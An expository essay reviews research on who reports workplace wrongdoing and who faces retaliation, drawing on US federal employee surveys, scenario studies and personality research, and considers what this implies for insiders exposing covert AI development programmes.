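# Who Reports Wrongdoing at Work and Who Is Punished for It: The Evidence and Its Bearing on Secret AI Programmes

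## What whistleblowing is and how it is studied

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing by someone who works, or used to work, in the organisation responsible for it. A nurse who tells the hospital board about falsified records is a whistleblower, and so is an engineer who writes to a safety regulator about a cracked weld. Researchers in management, psychology, accounting and law have studied who reports wrongdoing and what happens to them afterwards since about 1980. Near and Miceli (1996), in *Whistle-Blowing*, reviewed the research and asked whether two popular beliefs are true: that whistleblowers are crackpots, and that most of them suffer retaliation, meaning harm done or threatened to them because they reported.

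The answers have recently become relevant to AI policy, because some proposals for international limits on AI would rely partly on insiders to expose covert AI programmes. A covert AI programme is AI development that a state or company hides because it breaks an agreement or a law. Nobody has surveyed the staff of such a programme, so any forecast of how they would behave has to start from studies of people in other workplaces, many of them American civil servants who had some lawful place to take a complaint. Whether the findings apply to covert AI programmes depends first on what researchers counted as whistleblowing and how they measured it.

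### The definition

Much of the research starts from a definition that the management scholars Near and Miceli proposed in *Organizational Dissidence* (1985). Under this definition, whistleblowing occurs when former or current members of an organisation disclose "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers" to people or bodies that may be able to do something about them.

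A whistleblower must be an insider, though someone who reports after leaving still qualifies. The insider must also lack the authority to stop the practice, so a chief executive who cancels a crooked contract is not a whistleblower. Anonymous reports count, and so does role-prescribed reporting, where the job requires a report, as it does for internal auditors. Near and Miceli believed that earlier writers had overlooked people in such jobs. They gave the example of a Defense Department auditor who said his superiors transferred him against his will after he reported a contractor's pricing of aircraft parts.

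"Illegitimate" is the broadest term in the definition. Near and Miceli borrowed it from the sociologist Max Weber, for whom an organisation's authority to do something depends on its members and society accepting that authority. For example, some firms once required employees to buy the firm's products. This was normal practice until employees stopped accepting it, and it then became a wrong that somebody could report. On this account, whether a practice is wrong depends on the observer's judgement, so even a lawful practice can qualify. Suggesting an improvement to a practice that everyone accepts is not whistleblowing.

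The recipient may be inside the organisation (an internal channel, such as a supervisor or hotline) or outside it (an external channel, such as a regulator or journalist). Several earlier writers had counted only external reports as whistleblowing. Near and Miceli included both, partly because a report to anyone alerts the organisation that somebody knows, and partly because nobody yet had data showing that the two kinds of reporter differ.

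Not everyone uses Near and Miceli's 1985 definition. Fischer, Thielmann and Gollwitzer (2024), in *The role of personality in whistleblowing*, prefer Peter Jubb's 1999 definition, under which the disclosure must be non-obligatory, go to an outside body and get onto the public record. This excludes the auditors and everyone who told only a boss. Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens After Whistleblowing?*, use both definitions, quoting Jubb's "non-obligatory" and the 1985 wording in the same sentence and then drawing on a study of internal auditors. Witnesses are members of an organisation who have seen wrongdoing or hold direct evidence of it, whether or not they report it. Far fewer of them count as whistleblowers under Jubb's definition than under Near and Miceli's, and those who do probably ran the larger risks. Near and Miceli's definition fits the big surveys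 better, because those surveys count telling a supervisor as a report.

### Leaks, complaints, resignations and spying

Legislators have sometimes given up on defining whistleblowing. In 1994 an Australian Senate committee concluded that the definition mattered less than deciding which employees deserve protection, according to *Leaks, legislation and freedom of speech*, an article on whistleblower law. Whistleblowing and related acts are still worth distinguishing, because the people running a secret programme would treat them all as betrayal.

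Leaking normally means disclosing information through the news or social media, whether or not it exposes wrongdoing. An official who gives a reporter a draft budget to stop it from passing has leaked but exposed no wrongdoing, and many whistleblowers never contact a reporter. Raphaël Halet both leaked and blew the whistle. He worked in Luxembourg for the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). In 2012, after a former colleague's much larger leak had already reached the press, he gave a journalist sixteen confidential documents, fourteen of them tax returns. PwC had broken no law. Luxembourg's courts convicted Halet and fined him 1,000 euros. The prosecution argued, among other things, that the documents contained little that the public could not have found elsewhere.

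In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Halet's conviction violated his freedom of expression. The vote was twelve to five, according to ETUC's *Halet v Luxembourg*, a trade-union case summary. The judges declined to give a general definition of "whistleblower". They weighed the channel, the authenticity of the documents, Halet's good faith, the public interest, the damage and the severity of the penalty, and they accepted the press as a proper channel because the employer had done nothing illegal. The case is easier under the 1985 definition because Halet was an insider who disclosed a practice he thought illegitimate to someone who could act on it.

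*The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (Delmas, 2015) defines whistleblowing about state secrets as the unauthorised acquisition and disclosure of classified information. An official who took the same information to an authorised inspector would not be a whistleblower under this definition, but would be under Near and Miceli's.

An ordinary complaint concerns the speaker's own treatment, such as pay or a bad appraisal. Mohamed Nurmohamed, who ran the Mayfair office of the London estate agent Chestertons, told his superiors in 2013 that the company was misstating its accounts by two to three million pounds. He said this cut the commission of more than a hundred senior managers, including him. Chestertons dismissed him. British law had just begun to require that a worker reasonably believe a disclosure is in the public interest for it to be protected, and the company argued that this one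 served only private interests. The Court of Appeal, in *Chesterton Global Ltd & Anor v Nurmohamed & Anor* (2017), sided with Nurmohamed. It gave tribunals four factors to consider: how many people the disclosure serves, which of their interests are affected and how badly, the nature of the wrong, and who committed it. A report can evidently have a selfish motive and still be in the public interest. Nurmohamed also did not have to be right; the tribunal found his belief reasonable and made no finding that anyone had manipulated the accounts.

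The economist Albert Hirschman called resignation in protest "exit", as opposed to "voice". Elizabeth Wilmshurst, a deputy legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, is a clear example. She resigned in March 2003 because she thought the use of force against Iraq was unlawful without a further United Nations resolution. She gave her reasons in an internal minute, which the public read only two years later, when the Foreign Office released it under the Freedom of Information Act and the BBC published it (*Wilmshurst Resignation Letter*, 2005). The government told Parliament that resigning had been an honourable course (Hansard, *Iraq*, 2005).

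Jacob Coxon is harder to classify. He resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, two months before his shares would have vested, and wrote in public that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. The headline of *Scoop*, an Axios article (Mills, 2026), includes the word "whistleblower". But Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, only that he feared it would. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake. Anthropic's head of alignment science then publicly agreed with him about the danger. Coxon clearly spoke out, but it is less clear what he disclosed, and on a strict reading of the 1985 definition he is a dissenter who left rather than a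 whistleblower.

A spy passes secrets to a foreign power, usually for that power's benefit. Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear plant, gave photographs and details of it to the Sunday Times of London in 1986. Two years later a Jerusalem court, sitting in secret, convicted him of treason, espionage and assisting the enemy, according to the JTA news agency's *Court Convicts Vanunu of Treason, Espionage and Assisting Enemy*. It sentenced him to 18 years (JTA's *Vanunu Sentenced to 18 Years for Treason, Espionage*). A defence witness, writing in Eurozine's *Mordechai Vanunu*, recalled telling the judges that Vanunu had sold nothing to a foreign power and worked for none. By the 1985 definition Vanunu was a whistleblower if he thought the hidden arsenal illegitimate, but the verdict shows how little meeting that definition helps a defendant. Someone who took evidence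 of a covert AI programme to an international inspector would be even more exposed to a charge of spying, because the recipient would be a foreign body.

### From noticing to the organisation's response

Whistleblowing is a process with several points at which a person can drop out. The usual account comes from Dozier and Miceli, who in 1985 adapted a model of how bystanders decide to help in an emergency. As Fischer and colleagues summarise it, an employee has to notice the wrongdoing, judge that it calls for action, accept personal responsibility for acting, think of something that might work, choose a course, and find that its benefits outweigh its costs. The employee then reports the wrongdoing through the channel they have picked.

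In Near and Miceli's own model, the organisation then decides whether to stop the practice and whether to punish the person who reported it. They expected an organisation to be more likely to punish a whistleblower if it depends little on that person, and more likely to stop the practice if it has another way of getting what it wants. The cycle can start again, because an employee whom managers ignore may go to an outside body, and one whom they punish may report the punishment as a new wrong.

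Most people who notice wrongdoing may stay silent even if most people are not cowards, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that people who have noticed a wrong must pass four more steps before they report it: judging it serious, feeling responsible, finding a channel and accepting the consequences. If four in five of those who reach each step get past it, the share who report is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent.

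Real decisions are less orderly, and later versions of the model let the phases overlap and repeat. Fischer and colleagues describe an employee with a vague suspicion who weighs the risks of reporting first and looks for proof only if the odds seem good. Another employee cannot think of any remedy and so decides that the matter was never his responsibility. Figures on how many witnesses stay silent therefore leave out employees who were too frightened to look for proof, because they never became witnesses.

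### Four kinds of evidence

In surveys of witnesses, researchers ask employees whether they have seen wrongdoing, what they did and what followed. The great strength of these surveys is that they cover actual wrongdoing at work. They are typically biased because each account depends on one person's memory, often recorded in a single questionnaire, and people with a grievance may be keener to reply. A one-time survey also cannot easily establish whether a whistleblower's bad relations with the boss began before or after the report. Edirisinghe and colleagues found 34 studies of what happens after a report, of which 31 considered only the whistleblower's side and 20 had only American participants.

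Studies that use hypothetical scenarios describe an invented case to people and ask what they would do. The researcher can vary one detail at random, such as the size of a fraud, and hold the rest constant, so a difference in the answers must come from that detail. But respondents face no consequences for their answers, and the gap between what people say they would do and what witnesses do, called the intention–action gap, is wide enough to make scenarios a poor guide to how many people will report.

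Staged experiments avoid this problem by observing behaviour. In one (Bocchiaro and colleagues, 2012), participants could inform an ethics committee about a researcher's apparently wrongful conduct. Others use games played for money, in which one player can report another. The behaviour is real, but participants don't risk their livelihoods and hardly know each other, and the samples tend to be small.

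A study's method can affect its result. Psychologists often express the link between two things as a correlation, a number from −1 to 1, where zero means no straight-line relationship. In the comparison by Fischer and colleagues, the correlation between whistleblowing and a trait that covers sincerity and fairness was 0.30 in an economic game and 0.02 in Bocchiaro's experiment. Fischer and colleagues suspect that small samples contributed to the difference, and also that different set-ups bring different traits into play. Either way, a reader who saw only one of the two studies would put too much confidence in its result. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies into one weighted average, reduces the effect of chance but cannot remove a bias that all the studies share.

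The remaining source is archives of complaint files, court judgments and enforcement records. These don't depend on people's memories and can cover thousands of cases over many years. However, they omit witnesses who stayed silent, and court records overrepresent disputes that went badly. Archives are much more useful when combined with a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes conditions for one group but not for a similar group. For example, researchers can compare a state that passes a new law with a neighbouring state that does not. Even then, a rise in recorded reports may mean that employees became braver or that there was more wrongdoing to report.

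Some studies combine different types of evidence. *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions* (Miceli and Near, 1985) combines archival data with questionnaires from nearly 8,600 randomly selected employees of 15 organisations.

### The federal surveys

The largest body of witness surveys comes from the US Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears federal employees' appeals and studies the civil service. It surveyed staff at 15 agencies in 1980 and across the whole executive branch in 1983. Its two later rounds appear in *Whistleblowing in the Federal Government* (1993) and *Blowing The Whistle* (2011).

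| | 1992 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees sampled | 20,851 | 71,970 |
| Replies | 13,432 | about 42,000 |
| Response rate | 64% | 58% |
| Had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the past year | 17.7% | 11.1% |
| Witnesses among those who replied (rough calculation) | 2,400 | 4,700 |

The bottom row matters most. Of the 42,000 people who replied, only those who witnessed wrongdoing can provide evidence about reporting, and only those who reported it can say what happened to them. The Board warned that its margin of error reaches five percentage points in these smaller groups. Response rates also varied with the form of the questionnaire. In 2010, 59 per cent of those who received the survey electronically answered it, compared with 26 per cent of the Federal Aviation Administration employees who received it on paper.

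The surveys measure perceptions, as the Board stresses. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as fraud, waste or abuse. Ten people may have described the same incident, or one person may have ticked a box for something that happened every week, so the 17.7 per cent figure does not estimate how much wrongdoing there was. The reprisal figures also measure perceptions, because respondents judged both the harm and the motive behind it. "Report" in the questionnaire is also broader than "disclosure" in American law, where a federal appeals court has held that telling a wrongdoer about his own misconduct is not a disclosure.

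Most of what these witnesses saw was fairly ordinary. In 2010, 39 per cent named a badly managed programme as the most serious problem they had seen, while under 5 per cent named a substantial danger to public health or safety. The 1992 sample excluded the Federal Bureau of Investigation, and the list of departments and agencies that took part in 2010 includes no intelligence agencies.

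## How many witnesses report, and why stated intentions mislead

The reporting rate is the share of witnesses who report what they saw. It differs from the share of all employees who report, and the two can move in opposite directions. In 1980, 45 per cent of the American federal employees who answered a survey had seen illegal or wasteful activity, and 30 per cent of those witnesses reported it, or about 135 of every 1,000 employees. In 2010, only 11.1 per cent had seen such activity, but 65 per cent of them told somebody, or about 72 of every 1,000 employees. The share of employees who reported had nearly halved, while the reporting rate had more than doubled.

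Much of that doubling probably comes from a change in the question. "Reporting" can mean telling a friend, a manager or an outsider, and the rate depends heavily on which of these a survey counts.

### A workplace of 1,000 people

The 2010 figures from the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board are easier to grasp when scaled to an imaginary agency with 1,000 staff. In one year, 111 of them see wrongdoing. About 39 of the 111 tell nobody and about 72 tell someone. (The Board's text puts the silent group at 34 per cent and its table at 35.0 per cent, so the 72 could be 73.)

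| Whom the witnesses told | Share of witnesses | People out of 111 |
|---|---|---|
| A co-worker | 35.9% | 40 |
| Their immediate supervisor | 33.4% | 37 |
| A family member or friend | 20.5% | 23 |
| A higher-level supervisor | 19.9% | 22 |
| A union representative | 7.2% | 8 |
| The agency's inspector general (its internal watchdog) | 5.1% | 6 |
| A member of Congress or their staff | 1.8% | 2 |
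| The news media | 0.6% | Fewer than 1 |

Respondents could tick as many rows as applied, so someone who told a colleague, then a supervisor and then the inspector general appears three times. The table therefore cannot show exactly how many witnesses told a person with the authority to act. The share must lie between the 33 per cent who told their immediate supervisor and the 65 per cent who told anyone.

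Reports to outsiders are much rarer. Besides Congress and the media, the Board's list included law enforcement, an advocacy group and two federal watchdogs outside the agency. The shares for these six add up to 6.2 per cent of witnesses, or about 7 people out of 111, and the true figure is lower if anyone went to more than one. A further 8.8 per cent ticked "other", which could include a few more outside reports. People who do go outside have usually tried the inside first, and Fischer's *Personality Effects on Two Types of Whistleblowing Decisions* describes this pattern as a robust finding. An outside inspector who relied on a workforce like this one would hear from very few witnesses, and often only after their managers had.

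The figures cover a single year, concern mostly ordinary waste, and come from agencies where most staff had seen nothing wrong. In a covert AI programme the project itself would be the violation, so the share of staff who count as witnesses could be far above 11 per cent if they knew what they were working on.

### Why the surveys disagree

The earlier federal surveys found much lower reporting rates. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) found that 70 per cent of witnesses had stayed silent in 1980, and the same share in 1983. Surveys elsewhere vary just as widely. Fischer and colleagues cite one of military base employees and another of Australian public servants. *Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing* (Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis, 2022) cites the 2018 Global Business Ethics Survey, in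 which nearly 30 per cent of witnesses had not reported.

| Survey | Reporting rate |
|---|---|
| US military base (published 2004) | 26% |
| US federal agencies, 1980 | 30% |
| US federal government, 1983 | 30% |
| Australian public sector (published 2008) | 39% |
| US federal government, 1992 | 60% |
| US federal government, 2010 | 65% |
| Global Business Ethics Survey, 2018 | About 70% |

In 1980 and 1983 the federal questionnaire asked witnesses, yes or no, whether they had reported the activity "to any individual or group". In 1992 and 2010 it gave them a list of recipients to tick that included relatives, friends and co-workers. A witness who had only mentioned the activity to a co-worker would probably have answered no to the first version and ticked a box on the second. The share who told their immediate supervisor in 2010, 33 per cent, is close to the old overall rate of 30 per cent,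 which suggests that people in the early surveys took "report" to mean telling someone in charge.

The wording may not explain all of the later rise in reporting. The share of employees who had seen wrongdoing fell steeply over the period, and perhaps the cases that remained were the glaring ones that people are readier to report. But the 1983 survey is evidence against this. In the 14 agencies that took part both times, the share of witnesses dropped from 45 to 25 per cent in under three years, while the reporting rate barely moved, from 30 to 31 per cent. Congress also strengthened the law protecting federal whistleblowers in 1989, between the two pairs of surveys, and this may have contributed to the rise.

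Wording may also have affected the number of witnesses. In 1980 employees said which of ten listed kinds of wrongdoing they had seen, whereas in 1983 they first answered one general question. A list helps people remember what they have seen. The Board thought the change had some influence but probably did not explain the whole drop.

The overall reporting rate rose from 60 to 65 per cent between 1992 and 2010, but the shares who told a supervisor, a higher-level supervisor or the inspector general all fell slightly. The largest increase was in the "other" category, from 3.8 to 8.8 per cent. All of these changes are about the size of the survey's margin of error, and the Board concluded that witnesses' willingness to take action that could lead to change had not altered much.

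The Global Business Ethics Survey is harder to interpret because its rate is higher than even the federal one that counts conversations with friends. Company employees may be readier to report than civil servants, or the survey may count more conversations as reports. The kind of wrongdoing also matters. The military-base figure covers discrimination and safety problems as well as mismanagement, while the federal surveys dealt largely with waste. The public-sector surveys suggest that between a quarter and two-fifths of witnesses make what they themselves would call a report. The figures of 60 per cent and above include many conversations with people who could do nothing about the problem.

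### What people say they would do

Real witnesses are hard to find, so most researchers ask people to imagine witnessing wrongdoing. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* (Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 studies of what makes people willing to report. Of these, 117 used hypothetical scenarios and only 30 dealt with past events.

The best-known attempt to check whether intentions predict behaviour found almost no correlation between intending to report and actually reporting (0.05 on average). *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples with 18,781 people in total. Personal characteristics, workplace conditions and features of the wrongdoing were all more strongly related to what people intended than to what they had done. The threat of retaliation, for example, went with weaker intentions but had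 no clear link to action. Job satisfaction was an exception, with a correlation of −0.01 with intention and 0.19 with action.

*On the Appropriatness of Research Design*, by Bjørkelo and Bye, argues that the last figure should not be taken at face value. If it were, scenario studies would be almost worthless, but it rests on two studies. In one, researchers asked fast-food workers whether they would report a colleague who took or gave away French fries, and whether they had reported such a theft in the past year. The correlation between the two answers was 0.18, so the other study must have found an even lower one.

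The larger problem is that the fast-food workers stated their intentions after they had already reported or kept quiet. Suppose a worker intends to report a theft, does so, suffers for it and resolves never to report again. Her intention predicted her action, but a survey taken afterwards would count her as a reporter with no intention of reporting. This seems to happen. In a study of bank employees that Bjørkelo and Bye cite, those who had been through a whistleblowing case were less willing to report in a hypothetical one (a correlation of −0.20). The result for job satisfaction has the same flaw. Whistleblowers who are still in their jobs may be happier because the problem went away, so their satisfaction now is not evidence of how they felt when they decided to report.

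A more direct test would be to record people's intentions, wait, and see who reports. Bjørkelo and Bye could not find any study that had done this. They also checked 40 later studies that cited the 2005 meta-analysis, and none linked intended and actual reporting. The correlation of 0.05 is therefore weak evidence that intentions don't predict reporting, but there is no good estimate to replace it.

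*Intention without action?* (Oelrich, 2021) compared what some employees did about a suspected crime with what others said they would do. In 2017, Oelrich surveyed 1,416 employees of companies with at least 100 staff in China, Germany and Russia. Nearly a fifth had at some point suspected a significant economic crime, such as fraud or corruption, at their current company, and they said whether they had reported it. The rest imagined such a case and rated how likely they would be to report it, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). To compare the groups, Oelrich scored actually reporting as 5 and not reporting as 1.

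The imagined cases averaged 3.35 and the real ones 2.70. On this scoring, 2.70 means that about 42 per cent of the 233 real witnesses had reported, which is near the Australian figure. The 3.35 is harder to convert to a percentage because, in the main analysis of the imagined cases, roughly 325 of 906 respondents chose "undecided" and only about a quarter chose either end of the scale. A real witness who stays undecided has not reported, so some of the gap may come from people who would never have decided.

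More surprisingly, Oelrich found that much the same things mattered in both groups. Employees who feared the consequences were less likely to report, and those whose companies had compliance measures, such as a compliance officer, a code of conduct and ethics training, were more likely to. But the effects were larger among real witnesses. Each extra point on the fear scale lowered the reporting score by 0.32 among real witnesses and by 0.08 among people imagining the situation. Compliance measures raised it by 0.59 and 0.30 respectively. He concludes that scenario studies can identify which factors matter but should not be trusted to show how much each one matters.

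That is a sensible conclusion, though his figures probably exaggerate the difference. Real witnesses could score only 1 or 5, while the others could also choose any point in between. This makes the real witnesses' answers more spread out, which by itself inflates the effects. Dividing each effect by the spread of its group's answers gives a rough correction. The effect of fear is then still about twice as large among real witnesses (0.16 against 0.07), but the effects of compliance measures are nearly equal (0.30 against 0.26). This fits Oelrich's own checks, in which the result for compliance measures changed with the statistical method, while the result for fear was more robust but did not hold in every test.

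The fear scale has problems too. It combines worry about one's job with doubts about confidentiality and the expectation that nobody would investigate properly, so it partly measures the belief that reporting is futile. Real witnesses also rated their fears after the event, when those who had kept quiet had a reason to remember being frightened.

Even so, a poll asking AI researchers whether they would expose a secret programme would probably give decent evidence of what might sway them, but it would be a poor guide to how many would do it. It would likely overstate that number and understate how much fear would hold them back.

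### Personality, sex, age and rank

Psychologists have looked for a personality type that predicts who will report wrongdoing, using a model called HEXACO. It describes people by six broad traits: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience.

The most careful recent test, which Fischer published in 2025 after registering his predictions in advance, gave little support to the idea that personality predicts who reports wrongdoing. In the study, 724 people completed a personality questionnaire. A week later they imagined being a doctor in an overcrowded hospital that was cutting costs and sending patients home early, and chose whether to disclose this. Fischer expected honest and humble people to be more willing to disclose it, but found no significant effect. All six traits together accounted for 3 per cent of the variation in whether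 people chose to disclose, and 4 per cent in whether they chose an internal or an external channel.

Honesty-humility did matter for the choice of channel. A person one point higher on that scale had 57 per cent higher odds of going to someone inside the hospital rather than to the media or the authorities. Fischer had not predicted this in his registered plan, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it holds, the most scrupulous employees may be among the least likely to complain first to an outsider.

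Emotionality, a trait that includes fearfulness, might affect stated intentions and actions differently. In the hospital scenario, more emotional people were somewhat more likely to say they would report. In the staged experiment by Bocchiaro and colleagues, they were less likely to report, with a correlation of −0.25 according to Fischer and colleagues. Perhaps anxious people are quick to see danger both to patients and to themselves. But the evidence is thin, because neither result met the researchers' own standard for significance and a cost-cutting hospital is a very different setting from a psychology laboratory.

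Studies of people who recall their own whistleblowing give somewhat larger effects. Fischer and colleagues list a correlation of 0.26 for extraversion and 0.25 for "proactive personality", a tendency to change one's surroundings rather than put up with them. Reporting fraud is unlikely to make someone more extraverted, so the timing of the questionnaire matters less here. But these traits seem to matter less than the situation. In a 2012 study of actual whistleblowing that Bjørkelo and Bye discuss, a witness's sense of having leverage in the case predicted reporting better than a proactive personality did.

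Demographic differences can look large in a single survey. Among the federal witnesses of 1983, the Board found these reporting rates:

| Group of witnesses | Reporting rate |
|---|---|
| Men | 34% |
| Women | 22% |
| Aged 20–29 | 18% |
| Aged 50–59 | 40% |
| Up to 30 years' service | No more than 31% |
| Over 30 years' service | 42% |

The Board suggested that employees with more than 30 years' service had less to fear because many could retire. That is plausible, but long-serving staff also tend to hold higher grades, and witnesses in higher grades reported more often. Senior employees hear about more problems through their work, and their agencies more often expect them to speak up. The gap between men and women may have a similar cause, if men held more of the senior posts. These explanations cannot be separated using a table that breaks down the results by one characteristic at a time.

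Later research has not confirmed a demographic profile. Of the 12 studies of sex differences that Nicholls and colleagues found, five reported that women were more willing to blow the whistle and seven reported that men were. They found two studies of age, which disagreed. More educated people were more willing, as were people with stronger religious faith, though only two studies had looked at faith, one of them Bocchiaro's.

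The evidence on rank is confused partly because researchers divide the ranks differently. Bjørkelo and Bye cite a study of police officers as evidence that supervisors report more, which suggests that senior people are more likely to report. Nicholls and colleagues cite work by the same two researchers as evidence that lower-level employees, "such as supervisors", are more willing to report than senior managers. Both could be true if people in the middle of the hierarchy report most.

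Oelrich found that sex, rank and length of service had no significant effect on either actual reporting or stated intentions to report. Age had a significant effect on intentions but not on behaviour, although the estimated effect was nearly as large for actual witnesses as for people who imagined a case. His analysis of behaviour included only 215 witnesses, so he could easily have missed a modest effect.

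How wrong a witness thinks the act is appears to predict disclosure at least as well as these personal characteristics do. In Fischer's hospital scenario, people's judgements of how wrong the cost-cutting was correlated at 0.20 with their decisions to disclose it. They account for about 4 per cent of the variation in those decisions, roughly as much as all six personality traits together.

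## How serious the wrong is

Moral intensity is how strongly a situation calls for a moral response. Jones (1991) introduced the term in *Ethical Decision Making by Individuals in Organizations* because he thought ethical decisions depend on the issue itself as well as on the person and the workplace. He divided moral intensity into six components.

| Component | Meaning | More intense | Less intense |
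|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of consequences | Total harm to the victims | An act that injures 1,000 people | An act that injures 10 people in the same way |
| Social consensus | How far people agree that the act is wrong | A bribe in a country where people see bribery as corrupt | A bribe in a country where people accept it |
| Probability of effect | How likely the act is to cause the harm | Selling a car whose brakes will probably fail | Selling a car whose brakes might fail in rare conditions |
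| Temporal immediacy | How soon the harm will come | Dust that sets off asthma today | Dust that causes cancer in thirty years |
| Proximity | How close the observer feels to the victims | A fraud on colleagues' pensions | A fraud on strangers abroad |
| Concentration of effect | How few people bear a harm of a given size | Taking £10,000 from one pensioner | Taking £1 from each of 10,000 customers |

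The injury and bribery examples follow *Putting the Pieces Back Together*, a later article on the theory.

Kusyk and Schwartz (2025), in *Moral Intensity*, sorted 125 empirical papers by how each of the six components related to four stages of an ethical decision: noticing the issue, judging it, forming an intention and acting. Only magnitude and social consensus had a consistent positive association with these stages. The association was moderate for probability, immediacy and concentration, and weak for proximity. These papers cover ethical decisions in general, so they are only indirect evidence about witnesses deciding whether to report.

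In the review of intentions to report by Nicholls and colleagues, six of the seven studies of "moral intensity" linked it to stronger intentions, and the seventh did so partially. But Nicholls and colleagues define the term as the strength of a person's morals, which describes the witness, whereas Jones was describing the wrong. The review is therefore not a more direct test of whether the seriousness of the wrong matters.

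### Harm, perceived harm and proof

Surveys of witnesses rarely ask about all six components. They tend to ask whether the wrong was "serious", which could mean that it involved a lot of money, that the evidence was strong, or that the witness felt strongly about it. Suppose a payroll clerk finds a forged timesheet worth $300. She has the document and thinks the forgery is disgraceful. Her colleague has noticed odd totals that might mean a director has taken $2 million, but he can't tell, and he isn't very worried.

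Measured seriousness (money, frequency, danger to life), felt seriousness and strength of evidence therefore need not rise together. Even the measures usually rely on the witness's own account. In the 2010 survey by the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, witnesses estimated the cost of the worst thing they had seen by choosing a range. About 35 per cent chose more than $100,000, and another 35 per cent chose $5,000 to $100,000. About 44 per cent said the wrongdoing happened frequently.

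The Board also asked all respondents what would affect their decision to report if they saw wrongdoing tomorrow. The most common factor was having enough proof, which 74 per cent said would matter to some or a great extent. Fifty-eight per cent said the same of the worry that the matter might not be serious enough. American law, however, protects a federal employee whose conclusion was reasonable and does not require proof that it was right.

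Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, used the same survey to study actual reporting. They combined worries about proof and seriousness into a single scale, "doubts about the act", which makes statistical sense because people who have one worry tend to have the other. But their result therefore cannot show whether witnesses stay silent because the harm is small or because they can't prove the wrongdoing.

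### What witnesses reported

Dungan and colleagues counted witnesses as whistleblowers only if they had told a person or body able to act, such as a supervisor, an inspector general, a union or the press. Of the 3,677 witnesses who answered the question, 1,764 (48 per cent) had done so. This is a better estimate than the Board's 65 per cent, which includes people who told only a friend or co-worker.

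They then compared these 1,764 people with the 1,312 witnesses who had told nobody. Those who gave more weight to doubts about the act were less likely to have reported. Adding the frequency and estimated cost of the wrong significantly improved the prediction of who had reported, but adding length of service, education and supervisory status did not. The improvement alone doesn't show how much cost or frequency mattered, or in which direction. The result for doubts has the same timing problem as the fast-food study, because the witnesses rated their doubts about an imagined future case after they had reported or kept quiet in a real one.

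In their 1985 study of 15 organisations, Miceli and Near found that witnesses were more likely to have reported wrongdoing if their evidence was convincing, and also if the wrong was serious. This is probably the most useful finding on the subject, because it concerns actual reporting and separates evidence from seriousness. It may understate the importance of evidence, because the federal surveys tell respondents not to count rumours or things they have read in the newspaper.

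The type of wrongdoing matters too, but the more serious types aren't always reported more often. In *Does Type of Wrongdoing Affect the Whistle-Blowing Process?* (2004), Near, Rehg, Van Scotter and Miceli analysed a survey of employees at a large military base. Witnesses of mismanagement, sexual harassment or unspecified legal violations were significantly more likely to report than witnesses of stealing, waste, safety problems or discrimination. Most people would consider a danger to life more serious than mismanagement, yet witnesses of safety problems were less likely to report.

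Perhaps many of the safety problems were minor, such as a blocked fire exit. Harassment also has an identifiable victim, who may be the witness herself. This would fit Cassematis and Wortley's study of Australian public employees, as described by Nicholls and colleagues. In that study, how much the witness had suffered from the wrong and how serious it seemed both predicted reporting better than the witness's attitude to whistleblowing did. We can't tell from the military-base survey whether these explanations are right, because the types of wrongdoing also differed in cost, quality of evidence and extent of retaliation.

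In *Type of wrongdoing and whistle-blowing*, Somers and Casal studied financial fraud using a sample of management accountants. They too found that the type of wrong affected the likelihood of reporting and was related to how serious the wrong seemed.

Studies of intentions to report give more consistent results. In all 14 studies of severity that Nicholls and colleagues found, people were more willing to report more severe wrongs. In all six studies of frequency, they were more willing to report wrongs that happened more often. Single studies found the same for wrongs that had lasted longer and for deliberate wrongs.

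The wider literature is less unanimous. Khan, Saeed and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Whistleblowing Intention*, cite several studies in which perceived seriousness had no effect on intentions to report, though it did affect them among the Pakistani telecom employees they surveyed. Latan, Chiappetta Jabbour and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes You a Whistleblower?*, studied government employees in the United States and Indonesia and found slightly different results in the two countries, which they attribute to culture and whistleblower law. They define perceived seriousness as the observer's assessment of how large the consequences are, which covers only the first of Jones's components.

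Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran's comparison of intentions and actions suggests that all this work on intentions exaggerates how much seriousness matters. It is fairly safe to conclude that people report serious wrongs more often, other things being equal, but it is unclear how much more often.

### What people say would matter to them

The best-known evidence that seriousness matters most in decisions to report wrongdoing is a ranking from the Board's 2010 survey. The Board asked federal employees how important each of nine considerations would be in encouraging them to report an illegal or wasteful activity.

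| Consideration | Very important | Very or somewhat important |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to people's lives | 91.2% | 97% |
| Serious cost to the government | 60.0% | 92% |
| Something would be done to correct it | 57.4% | 90% |
| Serious ethical violation with a small cost | 48.5% | 82% |
| Confidentiality | 52.6% | 80% |
| Punishment for the wrongdoers | 38.3% | 71% |
| Protection from reprisal | 59.3% | 62% (probably about 85%) |
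| Recognition from management | 16.8% | 34% |
| Eligibility for a cash award | 6.7% | 16% |

The published figure for protection from reprisal is almost certainly wrong. According to the report's appendix, 59.3 per cent called it very important and only 2.5 per cent somewhat important. But the five answers in that row add up to just 76.9 per cent, while every other row adds up to between 99 and just over 100. If the missing 23.1 points belong under "somewhat important", the 2.5 should be about 25.6, and about 85 per cent in total called protection very or somewhat important. It would then rank fourth instead of seventh.

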